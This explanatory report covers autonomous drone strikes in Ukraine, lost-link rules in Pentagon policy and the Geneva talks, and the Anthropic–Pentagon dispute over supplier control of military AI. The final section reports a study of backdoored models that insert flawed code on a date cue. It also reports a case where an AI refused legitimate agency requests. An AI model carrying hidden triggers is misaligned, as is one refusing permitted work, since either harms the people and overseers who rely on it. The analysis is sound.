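Investigators had wreckage to examine after the attack of 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two dead and nine injured.

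Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that no pilot had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones they examined from attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small commercial computers made by Nvidia in the wreckage. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could read the files on it. These included pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone follow landmarks, and code that they said showed which objects the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

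Of these findings, the code is by far the strongest evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has described it publicly. A missing antenna makes a remote pilot unlikely, but it doesn't prove that software chose the target, because the drone could have been following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes. A fibre-optic drone also has a camera and needs no control antenna, but it would leave a spool and a trail of cable, and Meduza's list mentions neither. The computer shows that the drone could have processed images on board, but not what it used that capacity for.

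Reporters could check part of the account. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times the debris of two drones that had not exploded. The newspaper photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products, sold to students and start-ups and available in Russia only through resellers. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of the account.

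The drone also never carried out the choice that makes the case important. It failed to get round a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Kramer writes that its exact target was "most likely" the propane tanks, but this is an inference from the code, since nobody saw the drone reach them.

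Accounts differ on how much people had already decided. Kramer reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where software selected what to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a preprogrammed tool that had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, leaves out the petrol station and reports the commanders' conclusion that the drone was "guided fully autonomously". That could be true alongside Kramer's account, but the two accounts suggest different answers about who is to blame. In Kramer's account, people sent a bomb to a civilian petrol station, and the software selected, at most, whether it hit a tank or a pump.

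If the reading of the code is right, the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the wall, or seen Bubynets running and turned away, but pilots with a clear view also kill civilians. According to Human Rights Watch, attacks with small quadcopter drones in Kherson killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024.

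Bondar told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. There may have been earlier undocumented cases. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a September entry in the OECD's incident database, claims that another Russian model had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. Software generated the summary from a press article, so it is little more than a lead for investigators.

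### Does jamming push armies towards autonomy?

A person can approve each attack only with a working link, time to decide and attention to spare, and Carey argues that the war has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt up to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. He concludes that the requirement for human approval of every lethal attack is "effectively dead".

The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is rare in Ukraine and that an operator still approves or supervises most systems, while software handles terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. The conclusion is therefore too strong for Ukraine as a whole.

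Jamming is a good explanation for terminal guidance. If the link fails 300 metres from a lorry that the pilot has already chosen, the obvious remedy is software that steers the drone the rest of the way. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, which is why drones carry pictures of the terrain. An army has a similar reason to want drones that work without a connection when a provider can slow or withhold its service, as SpaceX did with Starlink, but neither problem requires software to choose the target.

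The shortage of operators comes closer to explaining that step. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and frontline units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, said the country needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield. His near-term plan was to let them fly from anywhere in Ukraine, which makes the command link longer and more important, but the eventual aim was full autonomy. Losing operators can therefore make an army more dependent on its command links for now while it looks for ways to do without them later.

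Workload would remain a problem even if every link were perfect. Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera pictures, an average of more than one a minute. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts may end up approving recommendations they have no time to examine. In air defence, a person who must approve every interception can also be too slow against a mass attack. Navies faced this problem long before the war in Ukraine. Carey notes that on warships with the American Aegis system, the commander selects a set of rules in advance instead of approving each shot.

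Neither of the summer's two cases shows that jamming was the reason for the drones' autonomy. Kokhanovskyy described a mode in which the drones searched without a link by design, but he did not say that jamming had forced the unit to use it. A need to resist jamming would explain the lack of an antenna in Zaporizhzhia, but a wish to spare pilots or to launch more drones than they could fly would explain it equally well.

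Jamming therefore seems a good explanation for software that finishes an attack, while the lack of people and time explains more of the interest in software that starts one. Jamming also worsens the shortage of pilots, because an army that loses most of its drones needs more drones and more pilots for every hit. Fibre-optic cable helps test how much of the interest in autonomy is due to jamming, because it defeats the jammer and leaves every decision with the pilot. If armies with plenty of cable still invest in software that selects targets within the cable's reach, jamming can't be their main reason.

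### Limits loaded before launch

Carey proposes moving the human decision to before launch, when a commander can still make it properly. The commander would choose the drone's program, which sets the kinds of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. The commander would also divide a map of the battlefield into cells, each with a risk class, a matching limit on autonomy and a time window.

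In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone certified for the task could attack on its own until the time window closed. Over a cell with a hospital, a person would have to decide unless the drone had a higher rating. The drone would change its behaviour when it crossed a line on the map or its clock passed a set time. It would need no message to do this, because its clock and its inertial navigation, which works out its position from its own movements, both keep working under jamming. When the window closed, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

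However, inertial navigation drifts. If the error grows to 1% of the distance flown, a drone that has travelled 10 km may be 100 metres from where its computer places it, so a boundary 50 metres from a hospital offers little protection. Carey proposes refusing certification for any cell where the likely error is too large.

The scheme would help with accountability because every cell would have an author, a time and an expiry, and investigators could ask whether the author had classified the cell correctly. Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are zones that commanders open to attack for a limited time.

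But a map goes out of date. A family may return to its house ten minutes after launch, and a jammed drone can't receive the correction. Shorter windows reduce this danger, but someone has to renew them, and Ukraine lacks trained people. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI as long as people made the final designations. But a commander who approves hundreds of machine-drafted cells in an afternoon would be in much the same position as the tired analyst approving targets, which Carey's plan is supposed to avoid.

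Preset limits also work only if the army setting them wants to restrain its weapons. If Kramer's account is right, people deliberately sent the drone in Zaporizhzhia to a petrol station, and a map drawn by the same people would have allowed the attack.

### When the signal comes back

A drone may also lose its permission to attack in flight, after which conditions improve. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examines this case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its link drops and its navigation becomes unreliable, so its software withdraws the permission. A few seconds later the link flickers back. If a single good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

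Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." He proposes that designers first list the conditions for each of a weapon's actions, such as a reliable position and a confirmed target before it may strike. The weapon should lose permission for an action as soon as a required condition fails. Depending on the mission, it should regain permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent sensor has confirmed it or an operator has given fresh approval. A thermostat works on a related principle when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to keep the boiler from switching every few seconds. The renewed permission should also lapse if the facts behind it change, for instance if the software starts tracking a different vehicle. Testers should then attack the recovery process and record when the weapon regains each permission.

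In a separate article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a mechanism outside the AI software should enforce such permissions, because an enemy who can mislead the software could otherwise cause it to bypass its own limits. Before a grave action, the weapon would pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation arrived. In effect, the strike would stop on silence, even if the aircraft kept flying.

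An enemy could jam continuously to create a safe haven. Oktenli replies to this objection that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it could still navigate, follow a target, pass on data or fly home. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of jamming, but a weapon that may follow a tank and not fire at it still leaves the tank intact. Jamming therefore gives the enemy some protection, which the army accepts in order to avoid firing on bad information.

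Waiting after an interruption limits cheap one-way drones the most. If a drone has 15 minutes of battery and must wait five minutes after each interruption before it may attack, one interruption uses up a third of its flight time and three use up all of it. Oktenli deliberately sets no universal waiting time, since a defensive gun under mass attack and a munition near civilians need different rules. Someone will have to choose the waiting time for each weapon, and commanders under pressure will want it to be short.

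## The Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks: rules for a weapon that has lost its operator

In November 2012, nine years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons. It included a rule for weapons that lose their command link. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing international rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text, and in November they gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument", which may or may not be binding.

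### The Pentagon's sentence on lost communications

The rule is a single sentence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, when they are "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". This includes a missile carried by a remotely piloted aircraft and, presumably, a small drone with a built-in warhead. The rule does not cover a missile on a crewed jet, probably because the pilot can still decide what to fire at when the radio fails. The directive as a whole excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it would probably exclude most fibre-optic drones.

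These weapons "must be designed" to follow the rule, so the duty falls on the people who develop and buy them.

The rule applies "in the event of degraded or lost communications", so it covers a patchy link as well as a dead one, whatever the cause. The directive sets no time after which a link counts as lost, so the designer chooses it.

During the interruption, the weapon may not "autonomously select and engage" new targets, but it may still fly, navigate, take pictures or return home. This is narrower than a rule requiring it to stop when it loses contact, since the weapon may still attack targets that a person had already selected.

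A weapon that has lost its link may still attack targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". If the operator has marked one lorry and the link then fails, the drone may hit that lorry but not the one behind it. Terminal guidance is therefore allowed. The directive doesn't explain this exemption, but there are good reasons for it. A person has already decided to attack that target, and homing missiles have worked this way for decades. If such missiles had to break off when they lost their link, an enemy could defeat them all with a jammer. The word "authorized" presumably means that a target chosen through a forged command doesn't qualify.

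The exemption itself has no time limit. A lorry that an operator selected half an hour ago still counts as a selected target, even if it has since driven into a market. Another provision partly fills this gap by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe that fits the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end the attack or seek more input from an operator.

The sentence also set a default that senior officials could override. Three of them could approve a weapon that did not comply with it, once before formal development and again before fielding. Most weapons designed to choose their own targets went through the same approval process, and the directive contained no separate lost-link rule for them.

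### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, does not include the sentence among its policies. Its glossary instead lists jamming and "communications degradation" as possible causes of a failure. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a lower standard than the least possible risk.

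An engineer could test whether a weapon complied with the old sentence by cutting the link in a trial and seeing whether it picked a new target. The newer wording's "acceptable level" is harder to test because someone must first decide what is acceptable. The newer wording covers more dangers, including decoys and faulty software, but the Pentagon could have kept the old sentence alongside it.

In practice the change may be small. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link drops has such a mode, so it needs approval from senior officials, much as before. Both editions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

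The 2023 edition is stricter about groups of targets. An operator may select a group, but it has to be a particular one, such as a certain formation of tanks. An operator can't select every tank of one model before takeoff and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

The directive also now requires a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time to end it or "obtain" more input. The 2012 edition said "seek". A jammed weapon can seek input without its operator ever receiving the request, but it can't obtain any, so it has to end the attack. The same rule now applies to a weapon that can't stay within the intended area.

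A later Pentagon memorandum ordered another update for about September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 edition is still the latest public text.

### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a measure under which states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

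The vocabulary comes from the Convention's 1996 protocol on mines. A self-destructing mine blows itself up. A self-deactivating one stops working when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out, and a self-neutralising one has a built-in device that makes it inoperable. All three mechanisms work without a signal, but a person needs a working link to deactivate a weapon remotely.

Suppose a drone can search for targets for 40 minutes and an enemy jams its link after ten. If its only safeguard is a remote off switch, it can keep searching for another 30 minutes and its operator can't stop it. A timer that ends the search after 15 minutes would cut that to five. But if the timer is the only safeguard, nobody can stop the drone earlier, even if the link works. With both, the operator can recall the drone while the link works, and the timer still ends the search if the link fails.

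The draft's "and/or" permits all three designs. A state could comply with the wording by buying the drone with only the off switch, and nobody could stop that drone while its link was jammed.

There are reasons to allow a choice. A gun on a warship has a crew beside it, so it hardly needs to destroy itself. A drone that blows up over a town may kill the people the rule is meant to protect. A sensible draft could require any weapon that may operate out of contact to have a mechanism that triggers automatically, and leave the choice open for the rest.

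The measure is also only something states "should" do, and the draft doesn't define "timely". The mine protocol is much more exact, requiring at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allowing no more than one in a thousand to still work as a mine after 120 days.

Other parts of the draft would be more useful for a weapon that has lost contact. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and prevent it from significantly changing those limits without a person involved. Like the map that Carey proposes, these limits still work without contact because people load them before launch. The draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

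### The text of September 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts between the December version and the final report. The group adopted the report overnight on 4–5 September, after the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock" so they could finish. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

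The final text still describes the weapons, states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the negotiators cut the references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also cut the references to design and development, which the December draft had covered in a separate paragraph. For lost links, that is probably the worst cut, because the designer decides, long before anyone launches a weapon, what it will do if it loses contact.

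The chair also dropped a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully. He explained the decision in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

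The deactivation measure is not on Human Rights Watch's list of cuts, so some form of it probably survived, though "and/or" may not have.

Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers mainly intended (United Nations transcript, 4 September). This matters for lost links because, on that reading, the text covers a drone that normally waits for an operator but can pick its own targets when jammed. The text also covers a weapon that chooses among a whole class of targets, but not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified. The Pentagon drew nearly the same distinction in its 2023 glossary.

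Türkiye then recorded its view that the agreement creates no new obligations, even where it uses the word "must", and doesn't require "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. It also said one paragraph leaves room for autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. A state that reads the text this way could let a weapon continue after a lost link, as long as somebody had approved the limits.

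### Control throughout the operation

By contrast, Austria's representative said in September that people "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, speaking at the preparatory meeting for the review conference. Taken literally, "always" would rule out any weapon that keeps choosing targets after its link has failed. Campaigners use the term "meaningful human control". Russia agreed at the same meeting that human control was important, but said each state should decide what form it takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

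The usual objection to continuous control comes from air defence. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 6 km away, travelling at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who must approve every shot has two seconds for each, which isn't enough to check anything.

The Pentagon's directive has included this exception since its first edition in 2012. That edition exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks and didn't select people as targets. The operators of such weapons are normally close by and can switch them off. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to weapons located away from the base they protect and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Supervision then depends on a command link, which an enemy can jam. The Department of Defense still defines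 a supervised weapon as one that lets an operator stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon fails, and it counts jamming as a failure. A remote weapon that nobody can stop when its link is jammed would seem not to qualify as supervised.

The objection is convincing for air defence, but states shouldn't apply it to drones that hunt for targets on the ground. The crew of a ship under missile attack has no time to use its working link to the gun, while a drone may search farmland for 40 minutes, which gives its operator plenty of time to step in but possibly no link to do it with. A rule could easily allow preset automatic defence of a known place for a short period and require a roaming weapon to stop searching when it loses contact.

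In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a school is one only while soldiers are using it. The restriction would therefore help when jamming prevents operators from updating a weapon after the soldiers have left. The ICRC also insisted that states must not weaken the draft's definition. Since 2021, it has wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and limit where and for how long the others operate, with human supervision and timely deactivation.

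The ICRC's position doesn't depend on a perfect command link, which is its main advantage over a demand for human control at every moment. But a limit on targets doesn't protect civilians standing next to a tank.

### A recall that fails

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search nine square kilometres of farmland for a rocket launcher. The munition can fly for 40 minutes, and that morning's reconnaissance found no civilians. Ten minutes into the flight, the enemy jams the link. Ten minutes later, families fleeing a village come down the road. A scout sees them and calls the operator, who sends the recall order three times without effect. The munition finds the launcher at the roadside, attacks it and kills six people.

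The law on this comes mainly from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, never joined it, but most lawyers regard its basic duties in attack as binding on everyone. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not launch an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If that becomes apparent during the attack, the attacker must cancel or suspend it.

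The legality of the commander's decision to launch depends on the information available at the time, so the families' later arrival doesn't make it unlawful. The commander had a duty to cancel once the scout called, but only as far as was feasible. Failing to get a recall order through jamming is not in itself a breach, although the commander should also have tried any other link and any way of warning the families.

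The commander's planning is more open to criticism. If jamming was routine in that area, a recall might fail, so the commander had to judge the attack as if no recall existed. On that basis, a 40-minute search near an inhabited village is hard to defend if ten minutes would have been enough. If the plan relied on the recall to protect civilians, the commander probably failed to take feasible precautions, and the state would be responsible for the breach.

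A war crime requires more, because under the statute of the International Criminal Court a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander launched the attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Misplaced trust in a radio link doesn't meet that test. The commander would find it harder to plead ignorance after a second or third failure of the same kind.

The operator did what was possible and seems blameless. That would change if the operator had seen the families and waited, or had kept quiet about the lost link.

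The designer's decision to let the munition keep searching without contact mattered most. A rule that ended the search after five minutes without contact would have stopped the munition five minutes before the families appeared. Yet the law of armed conflict rarely holds a company's engineer responsible. It requires the state to review whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. The December draft called for such reviews and for realistic tests, and a state that never tested the munition under jamming would have little excuse. Relatives of the dead might sue the manufacturer in a national court, but American courts largely shield contractors who build to the government's specifications.

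The enemy that jammed the link is probably not responsible. Jamming an incoming weapon is a lawful defence, and the enemy neither chose the target nor, as far as anyone knows, saw the families. It does have a duty to take feasible steps to keep civilians away from its launchers. Parking a launcher beside a road full of refugees may breach that duty, but the attacker would still be bound by its own duties. The answer would be different if the enemy had forged a command that steered the munition into the families, because the enemy would then have chosen the victims.

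The Pentagon's 2012 sentence might not have saved anyone. If the munition had been semi-autonomous and its operator had marked that launcher before the jamming began, the directive would have allowed it to finish the attack. The sentence restricted attacks on new targets, but bystanders are just as likely as new targets to appear during a long loss of contact.

Six civilians may therefore have died without anyone breaking the law. Ordinary artillery can produce the same result, since nobody can recall a shell. But a shell is in the air for a minute or so, whereas this munition was beyond recall for half an hour. The longer a weapon can keep attacking out of contact, the more its lawfulness has to depend on the decision to launch it.

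Assigning responsibility also depends on evidence. The operator's console could show when the recall order was sent, but the explosion may destroy the munition's own record, and wreckage leaves many questions unanswered, as the dispute over the Zaporizhzhia strike showed. The December draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating such incidents, but an army that investigates itself has obvious reasons to blame the jamming.

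### Two more years of talks

The Convention's review conference, held every five years, began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted it to order negotiations on a binding protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

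They failed, because the Convention works by consensus and any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

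Early on Saturday 21 November the parties agreed that a group of experts would develop an instrument over two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said it put the problem off for two more years, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had a mandate only to agree on elements of an instrument and must now develop the instrument itself, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

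Estimates of support for binding rules vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, or about 55% of all parties. Khaama Press gives around 100 for the November conference. The ICRC cites an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

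A majority of that size could write a treaty outside the Convention. Governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in Geneva had disappointed them. Russia has called it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons outside the Convention. Because opponents would have no veto, a separate treaty could replace "and/or" with "and" and limit how long a weapon may go without contact with its operator. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out, as they have with the mine and cluster munition treaties.

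## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier can switch off military software

A company that supplies software for a military system may be able to disable it after delivery if the software still depends on the company. In 2026 the Pentagon cited this possibility as a reason for labelling Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on government systems. A California court accepted this and struck down the label in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label under a different law, partly because of what Anthropic could train into a model before delivering it.

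### How a contract dispute turned into one about control

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing among other things that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

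On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, and the paperwork followed on 3 March. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt someone had crossed its red lines.

He also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Even by his account, the call was a proposed contract term. A commander who skipped it would have broken the agreement, but the software would still have run.

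### What a supplier can reach after delivery

A supplier has the most control when it hosts the model on its own computers. The customer sends each request to the supplier over a network, so the supplier can close the account, slow the service, block some requests or swap the model overnight. The supplier is then part of the command link, as SpaceX is for a drone steered through Starlink.

With a licence check, the software runs on the customer's computers but regularly checks with the supplier's server that it is still authorised to run. The software stops if the server replies that it is not, and its designers may also have made it stop if no reply arrives. A built-in expiry date needs no connection to the supplier, although a customer can discover it by setting the clock forward in a test.

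A supplier can also use an update to remove a function or change how the software behaves. It can do this at will if updates install automatically, but it can only offer the new version if the customer decides what to install.

Finally, the supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests. A model is a very large file of numbers set by training, and the tendency to refuse is stored in those numbers, so every copy has it and it works without a network connection. But the supplier cannot trigger a refusal at a chosen moment. If Anthropic objected to an operation, it could not use a refusal trained in months earlier to stop the operation the next day. It could do so with a shut-off signal, provided the signal could reach the machine.

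A supplier loses live control of its AI model when a customer runs a fixed copy on its own closed network, though the model keeps its trained refusals. The supplier does not process requests, the software cannot contact a licence server, and updates take effect only if the customer installs them. A hidden expiry date could still disable the software, which is one reason to test it before relying on it.

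Anthropic stated in declarations, which the government did not rebut, that it hands Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor and then has no access to it and cannot read users' requests. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, scores requests for risk, but Anthropic never receives the scores and the tool cannot intervene. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone relies on it. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also told the Washington court in a spring filing that it had no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch".

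However, Claude Gov reaches the Pentagon through partner platforms, and whoever runs the computers can turn them off. The declarations answer the charge against Anthropic, but they don't rule out another company interrupting the service.

A supplier could also train a model to behave normally until it meets a cue, such as a date or a place name. Nobody would have to send a signal, because the cue would turn up in ordinary work. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Using a fixed copy of the model would not protect against this, since the fault would already be in it on delivery. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did this to a model it supplied to the government.

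### Judge Lin's questions in March

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case on 24 March. Eric Hamilton, representing the government, argued that trust had broken down during the negotiations and that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with operations. Lin wondered why anyone would suspect that a company "might build in a kill switch" because it questioned how things worked, according to S&P Global. Hamilton did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once the government had deployed it. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way.

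On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended the designation and the wider bans on doing business with Anthropic. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes an American company a potential saboteur (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means.

### Why the August ruling rejected the sabotage claim

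Lin made her decision final on 27 August. Much of the ruling concerns free speech and due process, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also had to decide whether the company was a supply-chain risk under the first law, which defines the term as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

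By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on its intended kinds of task, and that the government had offered no evidence that such tests would miss a planted fault. The government also did not claim that its audit had found one. As for future models, the Pentagon decides whether to install them.

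Lin also found nothing about the danger that was specific to Anthropic's technology, since many defence suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly defended its contract terms. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government's conduct also weakened its case. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

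This reasoning seems right about the kill switch, because the government conceded the point. It is less reassuring about testing. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a fault triggered by a carefully chosen cue would be harder to find. The government lost partly because it offered no such evidence. But every large model has this weakness, so it is a reason to be careful about AI in weapons generally, with little reason to single out one supplier.

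### The appeals court and the government's best argument

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case, which concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, heard argument on 19 May and ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority held that manipulation does not have to be malicious. In this case too, the government had dropped its claim about interference after deployment, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory offer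 updates.

Judge Gregory Katsas gave the most persuasive version of the government's case. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to switch the software off remotely. If software that helps a ship's crew sort incoming missiles refused a request because it resembled a forbidden use, the crew would be in as much danger as if someone at Anthropic had blocked the request.

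Lin had described the terms of use as a contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Both judges can be right if she meant the copy the Pentagon already had and Katsas meant what the company might train into the next version.

The majority also pointed to Claude's refusals to perform tasks for government users. The California record contains one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that refusals can interfere with legitimate work, but it provides little evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different users.

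Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the Washington ruling, thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now also be a supply-chain risk.

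Katsas's argument is a good reason to buy a different model, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. It is a weaker reason to call the company a security risk, because a customer can plan around a refusal that the supplier has disclosed. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited much the same unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

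On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as active, despite Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation. The dispute may now matter less to the Pentagon's daily work. MeriTalk reported that the deadline for removing Anthropic's software was 29 September, and that Michael said in June the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete.

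### What the June memorandum requires

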